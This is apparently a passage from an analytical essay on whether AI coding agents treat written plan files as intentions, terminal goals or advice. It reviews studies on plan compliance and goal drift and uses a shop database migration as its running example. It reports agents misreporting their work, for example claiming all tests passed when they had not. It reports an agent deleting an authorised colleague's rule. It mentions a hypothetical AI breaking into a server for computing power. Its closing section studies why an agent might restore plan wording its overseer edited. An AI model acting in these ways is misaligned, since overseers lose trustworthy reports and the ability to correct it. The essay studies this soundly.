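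Leaving the shopkeeper in control requires the shopkeeper's attention. Chan and colleagues warn that people may ignore a monitoring system that raises too many alarms. A shopkeeper asked to approve every small departure from the plan will probably start approving requests unread, and the check will then stop very little.

It therefore makes sense to bind the agent only where a lapse would be hard to reverse. In the shop that is step six, since the agent can rewrite a bad script but may not be able to recover a database it has shut down. The check on the shutdown should name the condition that satisfies it, and the shopkeeper should be able to lift the check from an account the agent cannot use. The check should also have an end date, like the travel contract, which closes after 30 days and refunds the money if the agent has not finished. Otherwise, if the comparison script breaks and nobody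 repairs it, the shop could keep paying for a database that no program uses.

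## How firmly agents hold to written plans

A check on step six is worth setting up only if the agent might otherwise shut down the old database too early. That depends on how firmly agents hold to their plans, which researchers have begun to measure. They have found agents abandoning plans that still applied and continuing with plans that the user had changed.

### Following a plan for fixing bugs

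Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, gave coding agents a short plan for fixing faults in software and measured how closely they followed it. They analysed 21,120 runs by four models: GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small. The main tests used 497 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports from the code-sharing site GitHub. The plan was part of the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the model's input, and the scaffold did nothing to enforce it. It had four phases:

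1. Navigate: find and read the relevant code.
2. Reproduce: write a test that fails because of the bug.
3. Patch: edit the code.
4. Validate: test the edited code.

The compliance score combines three fractions:

- coverage = planned phases that occur in the run ÷ planned phases
- order = planned phases that first occur in the planned sequence ÷ planned phases
- fidelity = planned phases ÷ all the different phases in the plan or the run

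compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)

In one run, the agent reads some files, patches the code and submits the result, but the patch does not fix the bug. Two of the four planned phases occur, so coverage is 0.5. They occur in the right sequence, but the order score also divides by four, so it is 0.5 too. The agent does nothing outside the plan, so fidelity is 1. Compliance is the cube root of the product of these three scores, or about 0.63.

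The score also falls when an agent does something useful that the plan leaves out, so compliance is an imperfect measure of good work. For example, an agent that completes all four phases in order and then runs the project's existing tests has a fidelity of 4 ÷ 5 and a compliance of about 0.93.

With the standard plan, Devstral-small nearly always followed the phases in order but added others. GPT-5 mini often skipped reproduction on easy bugs, where the bug report usually gave enough information to find the fault, and kept closer to the plan on hard ones. DeepSeek-V3 rarely did anything outside the plan but left out parts of it. Compliance was significantly higher in the runs that fixed the bug for Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1, but the difference was not significant for the other two models.

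Liu and colleagues then tried seven variations. They removed the plan, cut the reproduction or validation phase, added a phase for existing tests or for a written summary, moved reproduction after the patch, and repeated the standard plan every five steps.

Without a plan, Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini worked much as they had with one, so part of their earlier compliance was habit from training. Their success rates fell slightly. The two DeepSeek models mostly just read the code and patched it. DeepSeek-R1 had followed the plan least closely of the four, yet its success rate fell substantially, so a plan can evidently help even an agent that often departs from it.

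Overall, agents did worse with an incomplete plan than with no plan. GPT-5 mini did much worse when the plan left out validation, which it relies on to catch its own bad patches. When the plan left out reproduction, GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small reproduced bugs less consistently than with no plan, and fixed fewer of them. DeepSeek-R1's results are harder to interpret because, in 349 tasks without the reproduction phase, it wrote its tool calls in the wrong format, and the repeated errors eventually ended the runs. DeepSeek-V3 did only slightly worse without validation.

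Following the full plan could also be a mistake. After repeated runs to allow for chance, each model fixed between 4 and 16 bugs only when it had no plan. Typically, the plan had led the model to write a faulty test and then keep changing the code to satisfy it. These agents behaved a little like Rao and Georgeff's blindly committed agent.

Repeating the plan every five steps raised the success rate of all four models and also raised DeepSeek-V3's compliance. Liu and colleagues suggest that, without these reminders, accumulating file contents and error messages make the plan less prominent. This is better evidence for rereading a plan than OpenAI's 25-hour run, which had no comparison. But the plan in this experiment was a generic four-phase routine, whereas a plan file records decisions about a particular job. The bugs may also have appeared in the models' training data. On 31 tasks from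 SWE-bench Pro, which is harder and less likely to overlap with training data, compliance was 13% lower on average.

Agents can also leave a plan by stopping too soon. In *Push Your Agent*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked agents to collect a set number of valid items from a code repository, and a separate program counted them. Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6 and Codex running GPT-5.4 completed many of the tasks that required 50 items, but only 3 of 9 in each condition when the tasks required 100. The shop's agent would have to get through many more items than that if it had to compare every customer record.

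### Plans and reports in real sessions

Benchmarks leave out how developers at work change their minds, interrupt and give vague instructions. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, examined 5,851 recorded sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects, mostly through Claude Code. To compare the agent's plan, the scaffold's log of its tool calls, and its final message to the user, they converted each into a sequence of actions, each one of six types, such as reading, writing and running commands.

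Their measure of departure from the plan is

divergence = 1 − (planned steps that appear in the log in the planned order ÷ planned steps)

Suppose an agent says it will read a script, edit it and run the tests. It then reads the script and edits it twice but runs no tests. Two of the three planned steps appear in the log, so divergence is about 0.33. In the 2,646 sessions with a usable plan, average divergence was 0.36, and agents never carried out 27.7% of their planned steps.

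That percentage is rough. An agent that planned to edit one file and edited another counts as having kept to its plan, which makes the figure too low. On the other hand, about a fifth of the steps in a hand-checked sample were ones the agent had never stated, added by the language model that extracted the plans from the agents' prose. Many of the steps that agents did state came from passing remarks during the work, and an agent might hold more firmly to a plan in a file that it rereads.

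Developers later changed the agent's code equally often whether or not it had kept to its plan, so leaving the plan was not a sign of bad work. Some of these departures may have been examples of the plasticity that Makowski recommends, though the data do not show whether the agent had a reason for them.

Readers are unlikely to be able to tell from the agents' final messages whether the agents kept to their plans. On average, the messages referred to 9.4% of the actions in the log, because a typical session had 59 actions and a typical message made four claims. When a language model tried to reconstruct the mix of actions from the message alone, it scored 0.20 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

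Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tested whether the message resembles the plan more than the work. They subtracted the share of the message's sequence that appears in the log from the share that appears in the plan. If the agent in the example says that it read the script, edited it and ran the tests, all of its message matches the plan and two-thirds matches the log, giving an index of +0.33. The index was above zero in 38.7% of sessions, and it rose with divergence (a correlation of 0.55). Messages matched the log more closely when agents followed their plans, and leaned towards the plan when agents had abandoned it.

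Part of this pattern results from how the index is calculated. If every planned step appears in the log in order, anything the report shares with the plan is also in the log, so the index cannot be above zero. The correlation therefore overstates how much agents tidy up their accounts. Some agents did misreport in this way, however. In one session the agent claimed that all the tests had passed, but the log contained only searches through the test files. The study cannot establish how common such claims are, because the language model that checked them agreed with a human reader only slightly more often than chance.

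The agent also writes the progress list in a plan file, so the list may be wrong. If session two of the shop's job marks step three as finished merely because it had planned to finish it, session three can find out what happened only by checking the database.

### Drift from a goal

An agent can also lose sight of the goal its steps serve, which is more serious than leaving out a step. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) tested this with a simulated investment fund. The system prompt gives the agent a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of its holdings. The agent then receives news stories and emails from stakeholders that favour a competing goal, such as profit, but no instruction to switch. All four models tested, from the Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o families, drifted to some degree, although the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens.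 Explicitly telling the agent to ignore the competing goal reduced drift significantly.

Drift was worse when agents had to pursue profit for a while and then return to reducing emissions. They failed to sell shares bought in the profit phase more often than they bought new shares of the wrong kind.

To find the cause of the drift, the researchers replaced the profit phase with meaningless filler of the same length. This produced little drift, so distance from the original instruction was not the main cause. They then kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's own replies with random text, and drift grew with the number of random replies. It seems agents tend to continue whatever pattern their earlier replies set, though most of the correlations supporting this explanation were not statistically significant.

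A year later, direct pressure had almost no effect on newer models. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, ran the same simulation with models including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the agent has invested all its money, their drift score is the share of it in the wrong stocks. Over 30 steps, every model except the older GPT-4o-mini scored at or near zero. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026) also found that recent models resist pressure applied once.

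Menon and colleagues then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted for 30 steps, with its record in their context. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had been steady on their own, mostly continued the drift. The versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reason at length before acting usually identified the right goal but did not fully return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to it fully. In a second simulation, where the agent orders patients in an emergency room, nearly all the models recovered, so the effect depends much on the setting.

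An agent that inherits a plan file gets much less than this, because the file leaves out most of what earlier sessions did. That may protect the agent. But a decision log can turn one session's lapse into a precedent for the next, and these experiments do not show how strong that influence would be.

In another experiment, Menon and colleagues had the agent trade for profit for 15 steps. They then rewrote the system prompt to make low emissions the goal, without announcing the change, and gave the agent 10 more steps. GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept trading for profit, while the reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually switched.

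The researchers could not tell whether the models that kept the old goal had overlooked the new text or disregarded it. The agent could not restore the old prompt, so the experiment shows that some models persisted with the old goal but gives no evidence that they would defend it. The shopkeeper's edit of step five was also unannounced, but it came between sessions, so the agent in session four would not have had 15 steps of its own work under the old wording in its context.

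How firmly an agent holds to an instruction also depends on what the instruction is about. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) found that coding agents readily dropped instructions that went against security or privacy but resisted pressure to drop instructions that protected them. Violations tended to increase as the context grew. The pressure came from comments in the code, which anyone with permission to edit the code can write. If the shop's plan told the agent to keep customers' addresses in a plain text file during the move, a comment warning about privacy might make it abandon that line, while a similar comment against encrypting the addresses would probably fail.

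### When the user changes the task partway

Users usually change their instructions by sending a message in the middle of a job, and the agent then has to decide how much of its work is still valid. Chowdhury (2026), in *Commitment Hierarchies under Intent Revision*, gives the example of an agent that has searched for hotels, filtered them by location and then filtered them by rating. The user now wants to be near the airport. The location results are out of date, and so are the rating results, because they came from the old list. But an agent that considers the rating filter by itself would wrongly keep its results, because the required rating hasn't changed.

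In 1,080 simulated travel tasks, an agent that carried on unchanged after the user changed the request always answered the old question. An agent that reused every stored result was right in 67% of cases. Starting again was always right, but 43% of the work repeated steps that were still valid. Chowdhury proved that no fixed rule that looks at one step at a time can be both safe and as efficient as possible. He instead has the language model classify the user's change once, and an ordinary program then traces the consequences through the recorded links between steps. With GPT-4o, this saved 90% of the avoidable work even when the user's message was indirect, compared with 44% when the model judged each step separately.

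The shopkeeper's edit has a consequence of this kind. In the agent's replacement for step four, each program writes to both databases, which is needed only to keep the databases matching while the programs move one at a time. If all the programs move on Sunday night while the shop is closed, the agent can copy the last changes then and leave their code alone. But step four still looks correct by itself, so an agent could easily rewrite eight programs unnecessarily. A note beside the step, "needed only while programs move separately", would let the agent see the connection.

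In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) interrupted agents carrying out 165 tasks on websites. When the user added a requirement partway, the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, completed about 55% of the tasks, and most of the adjustment happened within ten actions. Agents in the comparison runs never received the new message, so the figures do not show how often the model would have succeeded had it known the whole request from the start.

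*When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 125 tasks with checkable answers. Each task came either as one complete request or as a conversation in which the user added, replaced and withdrew requirements until the same request remained. Models got full marks on 58% to 64% of the complete requests, but on only 18% to 26% of the most heavily revised conversations.

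The length of the conversation accounted for only a small part of the drop in scores. The average score was 0.78 for a single message, 0.73 when the user gave the complete request first and then confirmed it many times, and 0.47 when the user revised the request. Shortening the conversation didn't reliably help. In a separate comparison with Qwen3.5-122B, two scaffolds that summarise or compact the history scored 0.35 and 0.39, while the model scored 0.37 with the history intact. A summary can preserve both the old requirement and the new one, or a conclusion that the agent drew from the old one.

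The score rose to 0.47 when a separate model kept a list of the requirements currently in force and struck out whatever depended on withdrawn ones. With a perfectly accurate list it reached 0.55, still well short of 0.78, because the old conversation remained in the context. So even a correct plan file may not be enough if the agent can still see the discussion that the new plan replaced.

The newest models have the same difficulty. In *SWE-Shift*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) saved coding agents' work partway through a task and had the agents continue from that point twice, once with nothing changed and once after an authorised change. The change might be a colleague's edit to the code, a revised goal, or a test result that was now out of date. All 17 systems succeeded less often after the change. The table shows the four best systems.

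| System | Nothing changed | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.4% | 24.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 62.0% | 18.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 53.8% | 16.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.2% | 12.6% |

The gap probably exaggerates the problem, because the runs with a change had to pass extra checks, such as whether the agent looked at the project's current state before editing. One agent wrote correct code but failed because it added a test to a file it was not supposed to touch. Other failures were more serious. In one, a colleague had added a shared rule about when the software may combine certain operations. GPT-5.6 Sol first used the rule, then deleted it while fixing the original bug, and all 39 original tests passed. An agent can therefore undo an authorised change without trying to protect its own plan.

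Huang and colleagues published details of two tasks in which the goal itself changed, both with GPT-5.6 Sol. In both, the agent worked toward the new goal but did not meet it. One task originally asked the agent to turn off a check for duplicated code when a setting was zero, and the revised request was to avoid even reading the files. The agent stopped the program from reading the files, but the program still computed similarities. The agent had also failed the unchanged version of both tasks, so these cases are weak evidence about the effect of changing a goal.

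Giving the agents more computation made little difference beyond a certain point. With five systems, the researchers tried announcing the change, letting the agent look up the current state, and finally removing the conversation from before the change. Removing the old conversation helped most for four of the five. The three measures together added 6 to 9 percentage points to the share of cases in which the agent succeeded both with and without the change, but that share stayed below 18%.

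Chowdhury found a larger effect in 120 runs with GPT-5. When the agent kept its work and the full message history, it passed 11% of the tests, no better than starting again. When it kept its work but had only a statement of what was done and what remained in place of the history, it passed 52%.

*Apodex 1.1* (2026) describes a research agent that accepts messages while it works, updates its task board and cancels the entries that a change affects. If the user changes the objective itself, the system starts a new task and carries over whatever is still valid. This describes the design, not how well it works.

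### Reconsideration without full revision

A planner who is stable in Bratman's sense keeps a plan by default and reopens it when there is good reason. The agents in these experiments often did neither. They skipped planned steps. Liu and colleagues suggest training habits and a crowded context as explanations, but neither is a reason to abandon a step. The agents also kept following a goal or requirement after the text in front of them had replaced it. A plausible cause of both failures is that an agent's next action depends heavily on trained habits and on the recent record of actions. A written plan also influences that action, but it gets no extra weight just because somebody decided on it.

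Bratman judges an unreflective habit by its consequences, so continuing without thinking is not irrational in itself. A habit of carrying on serves an agent well on most jobs, when nobody changes anything, but it is a bad habit if it stays just as strong after the principal has edited the plan. By that standard, the models that adopted GPT-4o-mini's drift had an unreasonable habit, since their instructions still contained the original goal and they had no evidence against it.

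The results for reasoning models are more encouraging. With reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 noticed the reversed goal that it otherwise missed, so a model that reconsiders can often reach the right answer. But several agents reconsidered successfully and then revised only part of what they had done. In the investment simulation, agents that had correctly gone back to pursuing profit put new money into the right stocks but left their old holdings alone. Cariani's distinction between reconsideration and revision fits these cases well. Reading the new step is easier than finding everything that depended on the old one.

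It is therefore safer for a principal to edit the plan between sessions, or to start a new session after a major change, than to add a correction to a long conversation. Claude Code's option to clear the planning conversation once the user approves the plan has the same advantage. But clearing the conversation also removes the evidence behind earlier decisions, so the plan file has to record the reason for each step and what the step depends on. Outdated material also has to be deleted from the file. The shop's log, for example, still contains the decision to switch programs one at a time, the kind of leftover requirement that misled the models in the revised conversations.

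This evidence has limits. The simulated fund offers only two goals, and the right one is always fairly clear, which is seldom true of real work. Language models wrote or acted out most of the users' changes of mind. Huang and colleagues made only one change per run. The plan-following and goal-reversal results come from models released in 2025 or earlier. Direct pressure lost most of its effect within about a year, so the other weaknesses may shrink too. The studies are also hard to compare because each defines drift or compliance differently. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) concludes that testers still lack an agreed criterion for whether an agent has maintained its goal.

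None of the experiments reproduces the shopkeeper's edit. The changes were in a system prompt, a chat message or the code, never in a plan file that the agent had written and would reread in a new session. An agent starting session four would have no old conversation to be misled by, but it would have a file in its own wording that contradicts itself. A simple test would be to edit one step, leave the log unchanged, and see which line the agent follows in the next session.

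## Whether a written plan works as an intention, a terminal goal or advice

Suppose the agent starts session four of the original job, reads "Switch programs one at a time" and does so. It may be keeping to a method it regards as settled, as Bratman's planners do. It may value switching programs one at a time as an end in itself. Or it may have taken the line as a suggestion, looked at the code, and decided it would have worked this way anyway. As long as nothing changes, the agent behaves the same way in all three cases.

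### Stored sentences in the role of plans

In *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini make the best case for treating a written plan as an intention. They describe a language agent as a language model joined to files of ordinary sentences, which play the roles of its beliefs, desires, plans and observations. The program around the model gives each sentence its role by determining how the model uses it.

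The main example is Smallville, a simulated village that Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each villager starts with a written backstory that includes its goals. The program records what the villager observes as sentences and has a language model score them for importance. Each day, it gives the model the important ones and asks for a plan. One villager wakes up with the goal of running in a local election and spends the day asking neighbours for their votes. The plan shapes what a villager does, and the villager can revise it during the day.

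On this account, "Copy the existing records across in batches" is a plan because the agent reads it, acts on it, and changes it when something goes wrong. Bratman also identifies intentions by their effects, so the two views fit together well. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini require only that the agent behave as though it had beliefs and desires. They also expect it to distinguish means from ends. For example, an agent whose goal is to open chests, and which knows that keys open them, will collect only as many keys as it needs.

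Commenters doubted that a stored sentence must mean the same thing to the agent as it does to a human reader. A programmer could build an agent that writes the opposite of each task in its task list and reverses it when reading, so that "Shut down the old database" would lead the agent to keep the database running. The two philosophers replied that anyone who knows how the program works could translate the list.

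That reply works best for an agent whose program handles plans separately from other text. In a coding agent, the scaffold puts the plan file into the same context window as code, error messages and conversation, and usually nothing in the program makes the model treat the plan's steps as settled. Standing instructions may tell the model to follow the file, but how much weight it then gives the file depends on its training and can't be determined by studying the scaffold.

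Another worry was that the model might have acquired aims of its own in training. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini replied, in part, that the model has no information that its output controls an agent. This is no longer true of coding agents, whose scaffolds send the model a list of the tools it can use.

### The aim line as a terminal goal

A session that starts with an empty context window does not include the shopkeeper's original request. If the top line of the file is the only record of the aim, that line justifies all the steps below it, but nothing in the file justifies the line itself. An agent working strictly from the file would have no grounds for stopping if the move became pointless, because the file does not give the reason for the move. Codex's goal mode makes the terminal-goal reading more plausible, since the scaffold restarts the agent whenever it stops short of the objective.

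But an aim can be the last reason on record without being wanted for its own sake. A courier may have an address on a slip of paper and no idea why the parcel matters, and will still turn back if the sender phones to cancel. The courier is going there because the sender asked, though that reason isn't written on the slip. An agent could treat the aim line the same way. Adding "The shopkeeper wants this in order to pay less for hosting" would remove much of the doubt.

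If the terminal goal consists only of a line in a file, anyone who rewrites the line replaces the goal, and in the next session the agent pursues the new goal with no memory of the old one. The agent could keep the old goal only if something else still supported it, such as an earlier conversation, another line in the file or the model's training.

### Plans as a resource for action

Suchman (1985) argued in *Plans and Situated Actions* that plans do not direct what people do. She studied people trying to work a large photocopier with a computerised help system, which was designed on the assumption that users' actions carry out underlying plans. She argued that plans are necessarily vague, because nobody can foresee the circumstances in which they will act. Afterwards, people describe what they did as if it had followed the plan, and leave out the improvising.

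Suchman begins by comparing two ways of navigating. A European navigator charts a course and relates every move to it. A navigator from Truk, in the Pacific, sets off towards an objective and steers by the wind, waves and stars. The Trukese navigator can point to the objective at any moment but cannot describe the course. Suchman thinks that all action is essentially like the Trukese navigator's, however much planning precedes it. Her 1987 book makes the point with a map, saying it would be absurd to claim that the map controlled the traveller's movements (quoted in Svein 2023, *planer og situert handling*).

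Agre and Chapman (1988), in *What are plans for?*, applied a similar idea to artificial agents. They contrast a plan as a program, which a simple mechanism executes step by step, with a plan as communication, which the user has to interpret. Agre gave three people one-sentence directions from his flat in Boston to the subway, about three blocks away. The directions didn't mention a missing street sign, a detour around a fence or a parking lot that walkers might mistake for a turning, but all three people arrived. Agre and Chapman see a plan as one resource among others for someone who continually redecides what to do. Chapman later wrote in *AI Magazine* that plans are not necessary for activity, or even necessarily useful.

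Agre and Chapman also suggest that using your own plan is much like using someone else's. This comparison suits an agent that rereads a file from a session it cannot remember. Like the directions, the file depends on the reader's good sense. Step three, for example, gives no batch size and no instructions for a batch that fails halfway.

But an agent can interpret a plan too loosely. Agre and Chapman watched people play video games together. When one player told another not to go below a certain line on the screen, everyone eventually went below it, because they understood that the moment the instruction applied to had passed. An agent that read "Do not shut down the old database before the comparison has run" the same way might wrongly conclude that the ban had lapsed.

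Agre and Chapman, like Bratman, think plans are partial, but they differ from him over options that conflict with the plan. Bratman's planner normally leaves such options out of consideration, whereas Agre and Chapman's weighs the plan together with everything else in view.

If a plan only helps, something else must mostly determine what the agent does, and in a language model the obvious candidate is habit from training. Two of the models that Liu and colleagues tested fixed bugs in much the same way with or without a plan. In *Context-dependent consequentialism*, an unfinished dialogue from an online forum, one participant argues that learned habits could combine into competent work without any fixed goal. Such an AI might carry out a six-month research project and know how to break into a server for more computing power, yet never be inclined to break in. The other participant replies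 that original research constantly requires noticing what one lacks and finding a way to get it, so an AI that has learned this pattern well enough would apply it almost everywhere.

The reply is a good reason to expect capable agents to keep working towards an aim when a step fails, but it doesn't show that they would keep the aim if the principal gave them a new instruction.

### The critique from reinforcement learning

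*Plans, Planning, and Intention*, an abstract for a 2026 conference, criticizes Bratman's theory from the standpoint of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns the value of actions from their results. Some of these agents also learn how likely each action is to lead to each situation, so they can plan by simulating sequences of actions and calculating the expected outcome.

The abstract takes Bratman to hold that forming an intention ends deliberation and comes before planning, and that it turns a person's attention from ends to means. If planning is simulation, both claims are doubtful, because simulating the options is deliberating, and the value of an end depends on the means that would lead to it, so the agent chooses them together. The evidence is that, in experiments where a first choice affects which options appear later, people's first choices reflect the later rewards and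 the chances of reaching them.

The shop case supports the point about means and ends, because the failure of step four also made switching the programs one at a time less attractive.

The point about deliberation is weaker. A person can simulate, choose and then stop simulating, and Bratman is mainly interested in what happens between the choice and the action, which may be days apart. By session four, the file contains all that remains of session one's reasoning. The agent can run the simulation again and treat the file as advice, or it can rely on the stored result, which then functions as an intention. We can find out which it does only by changing something and seeing whether the agent recalculates.

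### Three tests

The three tests below and their predictions are this reference's own analysis.

- **Remove the reason.** Give the agent a fact that makes a line of the plan pointless, without any new instruction. An agent that holds the line as an intention should reopen it, and one that holds it as a terminal goal should carry on. This test hardly separates intention from advice, since an agent taking advice would usually drop the line too.
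- **Offer a better means.** Vary how much better the alternative is, and give the same choice to a second agent that has all the same facts but no plan. If the line is only advice, the two agents should switch at about the same point. If it is an intention, the agent with the plan should ignore small gains and reconsider for large ones. If it is a terminal goal, no gain should be large enough. The offer has to come before work on the step begins, because half-finished work is itself a reason to continue.
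- **Let the principal edit the text.** An agent with an intention that depends on the principal's wishes should adopt the new wording and revise whatever relied on the old one.

The table applies one test to each line of the shop's original file. The last three columns give the expected behaviour if the line works as an intention, a terminal goal or advice.

| Line | What changes | Intention | Terminal goal | Advice |
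|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aim: move every record | The old host cuts its price, which was the only reason to move | Asks whether to go on | Carries on | Stops or carries on, depending on its training |
| 1. List tables and programs | The shopkeeper supplies a complete list | Uses the list | Makes its own anyway | Uses the list, or rereads the code from habit |
| 2. Create matching tables | An import tool would do it and save two minutes | Creates them as planned | Creates them as planned | Uses the tool |
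| 3. Copy records in batches | A tool would take ten minutes instead of six hours | Reconsiders and probably uses the tool | Copies in batches | Uses the tool |
| 4. Send new changes across | The shop will take no orders during the move | Drops the step | Sets it up anyway | Drops it, or sets it up because such moves usually include it |
| 5. Switch programs one at a time | The shopkeeper rewrites it: all on Sunday night | Follows the new wording and revises step four and the log | Switches one at a time, if it still knows the old wording | Follows whichever line the rest of its context favours |
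| 6. Shut down the old database | The shopkeeper rewrites it: keep it for another month | Leaves it running | Shuts it down, if it still knows the old wording | Leaves it running, unless a habit of tidying up prevails |
| Decision: one at a time, to contain faults | All the programs turn out to share one piece of code | Reopens the decision | Keeps it | Chooses a method from the code |

Different lines of a plan can work differently, one as a terminal goal and another as advice. An agent whose terminal goal is to complete the move would still use the faster copying tool, because the tool helps complete it. Being flexible about the steps is therefore no evidence that the agent is flexible about the aim, so each line needs its own test.

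### What existing results suggest

No experiment has applied any of these tests to a plan file that an agent wrote and then reread. Some published results come close.

The unannounced change of goal in Menon and colleagues' trading simulation is the closest case to an edit by the principal. Some models switched at once, so the old goal was not terminal for them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually switched only when it reasoned at length, so in the other runs it probably overlooked the new text rather than holding on to a terminal goal. The agents that took up a user's new request but left in place work that depended on the old one fell short of Bratman's norms, and behaved roughly as one would expect if the written goal were one influence among several.

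Nobody has offered agents a series of gradually better alternatives to a written step. In the closest result, GPT-5 mini often skipped the planned test when a bug was easy, much as people ignore advice they don't need.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, came closest to removing the reason for an action. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open model from OpenAI, move through a grid towards a goal square, with the whole grid in view. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent collected the key in every run. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, it collected the key in 17% of runs. It reached the goal in 98.9% of these runs and rarely made a wasteful move, but three-quarters of the wasteful moves were towards the key.

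In another grid, two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it. The agent picked up the key in 67.3% of runs and reached the goal in 71.4%, compared with 75.5% in the same grid without a key.

The prediction that a language agent would collect keys only when they help was mostly right for this model. An agent that wanted keys for their own sake would probably have collected the spare key far more than 17% of the time. The model seems to have had a weak attraction to keys that affected its choice when little else favoured either route. But a key is a prominent object with a familiar use, and a line of text about database tables may attract an agent more or less than a key does.

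These results suggest that the steps of a written plan work more like advice than intentions, at least when the scaffold doesn't enforce the plan. None of the results requires a terminal goal to explain it.

### How a means can harden into an end

Intrinsification is the process by which something wanted as a means comes to be wanted for its own sake. The clearest examples come from agents that learned entirely from rewards. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe an agent that Langosco and colleagues trained to open chests with keys, in a setting with many chests and few keys. In a new setting with many keys and few chests, the agent turned out to have the goal of collecting keys as well. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to gather apples among monsters. It learned to pick up shields, and kept picking them up where there were no monsters. In training, picking up a key or a shield regularly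 led to reward, so training strengthened that behavior itself.

Learning from human choices can have the same result. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an assistant sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She might enjoy vegetables or want to be healthy. According to the paper, common methods of learning what people want don't separate these motives, and an agent that treats Alice's means as her ends can produce very bad outcomes in some environments.

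Step five of the shop's plan cannot become an end in this way, because the model's weights stay the same while the agent works. Training can turn a means into an end only if the means recurs across many jobs, such as passing tests, completing a progress list or keeping a plan file consistent. If consistency had become an end for an agent, it might change the shopkeeper's new step five just to make it match the log.

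A plan file can also produce behaviour that looks like intrinsification when the agent's goals have not changed. Suppose session two tidies the log and shortens "Switch programs one at a time, so that a fault in one does not stop the others" to "Switch programs one at a time". A later session that learns about the shared code cannot tell that the reason for the decision no longer holds, so it keeps switching programs one at a time as if that mattered in itself. Putting the reason back into the file should fix this. If the agent still switched them one at a time, the cause would more likely be its training.

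To provide good evidence of intrinsification, an agent should be able to state that the reason for a means no longer holds and still pursue the means, even when this sets back the aim the means once served. It should do this under different wordings and in different jobs. An agent that only keeps going after a reason has disappeared could be acting from habit or inattention. The spare-key result meets few of these conditions. Arghal and colleagues did not test whether the agent would give up something substantial for the key, and no one has looked for intrinsification of a step in a written plan.

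### The text, the weights and the loop

If an agent keeps to its plan, the commitment could lie in the text of the file, in the model's trained weights, or in the loop that returns the text to the model's context. An experimenter can test each of these by changing it and holding the other two fixed.

New text, the model's weights and repetition of the plan all seem to affect how a written plan works. New text redirected several models in the trading simulation. Two Qwen models with different weights treated cancelled promises very differently, and repeating the plan helped every model in the bug-fixing study.

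Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, argues that agency depends on how a system's parts are organised rather than on which parts it has. A language model can reason fluently without durable commitments, and a memory can store facts that the system never uses at the right time. Commitment to a plan seems to depend on organisation in the same way. A written plan doesn't commit the agent to anything if no session opens the file, and a model that reliably follows plans has nothing to follow if the file is empty.

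The loop can also weaken a plan, because each rereading gives the agent a chance to reconsider it. OpenAI's template includes an instruction to go on to the next milestone without asking, which reminds the agent of the plan without prompting it to reconsider. If a scaffold included the question "Is this still the best approach?" at every step, the same file would become a list of suggestions. The prompt's writer therefore has some control over how stable the plan is, even without editing the file.

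The shopkeeper can edit the text but not the weights, and may have only a few settings for the loop. This division is fairly safe for now because everything specific to the shop's job is in text the shopkeeper can read. If an agent updated its own weights while it worked, it could carry step five into the next session without the file, and the shopkeeper's edit would then change only part of what the agent was committed to.

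## What would make an agent defend its plan

Holding step five as an intention or a resolution gives the shop's agent no reason to restore the old wording after the shopkeeper changes it, or to lock the file beforehand. An agent that did either would need some other motive, such as a goal that the edit threatens, a trained drive to finish what it has started, an instruction to protect the plan, concern for people who rely on it, or an attachment to the step for its own sake.

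### What the edit to step five puts at risk

Suppose the agent judges that it would complete the original task with probability 0.9 if it switched the programs one at a time, but only 0.6 if it switched them all on Sunday night, because it would then have two hours to find and fix any fault. If the agent values completing the original task at 100 and cares about nothing else, the old step is worth 90 to it and the new step 60, so it loses 30 by accepting the edit. This gives it a motive to restore the old wording, unless doing so is likely to lose it more than 30, for instance because the shopkeeper would notice and cancel the job. The motive comes from ordinary reasoning about means, even though the agent's terminal goal hasn't changed.

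An agent that values doing what the shopkeeper now wants, by contrast, loses nothing by accepting the edit. The shopkeeper wants a Sunday switch, so moving the programs one at a time would achieve nothing this agent values, however safely it went. The agent still expects the Sunday switch to fail four times in ten, and it should tell the shopkeeper, who may not know.

An agent that values the shopkeeper's interests as the agent itself judges them is the awkward case, because it might reverse the edit for the shopkeeper's own good. But the edit is evidence that the shopkeeper may know something the agent doesn't, such as that the old host will close the account on Monday, which would make a gradual switch fail. If the agent puts the chance of such a reason above one in three, the old step's chance of success falls below 0.6, and the agent should prefer the new step even by its own estimate.

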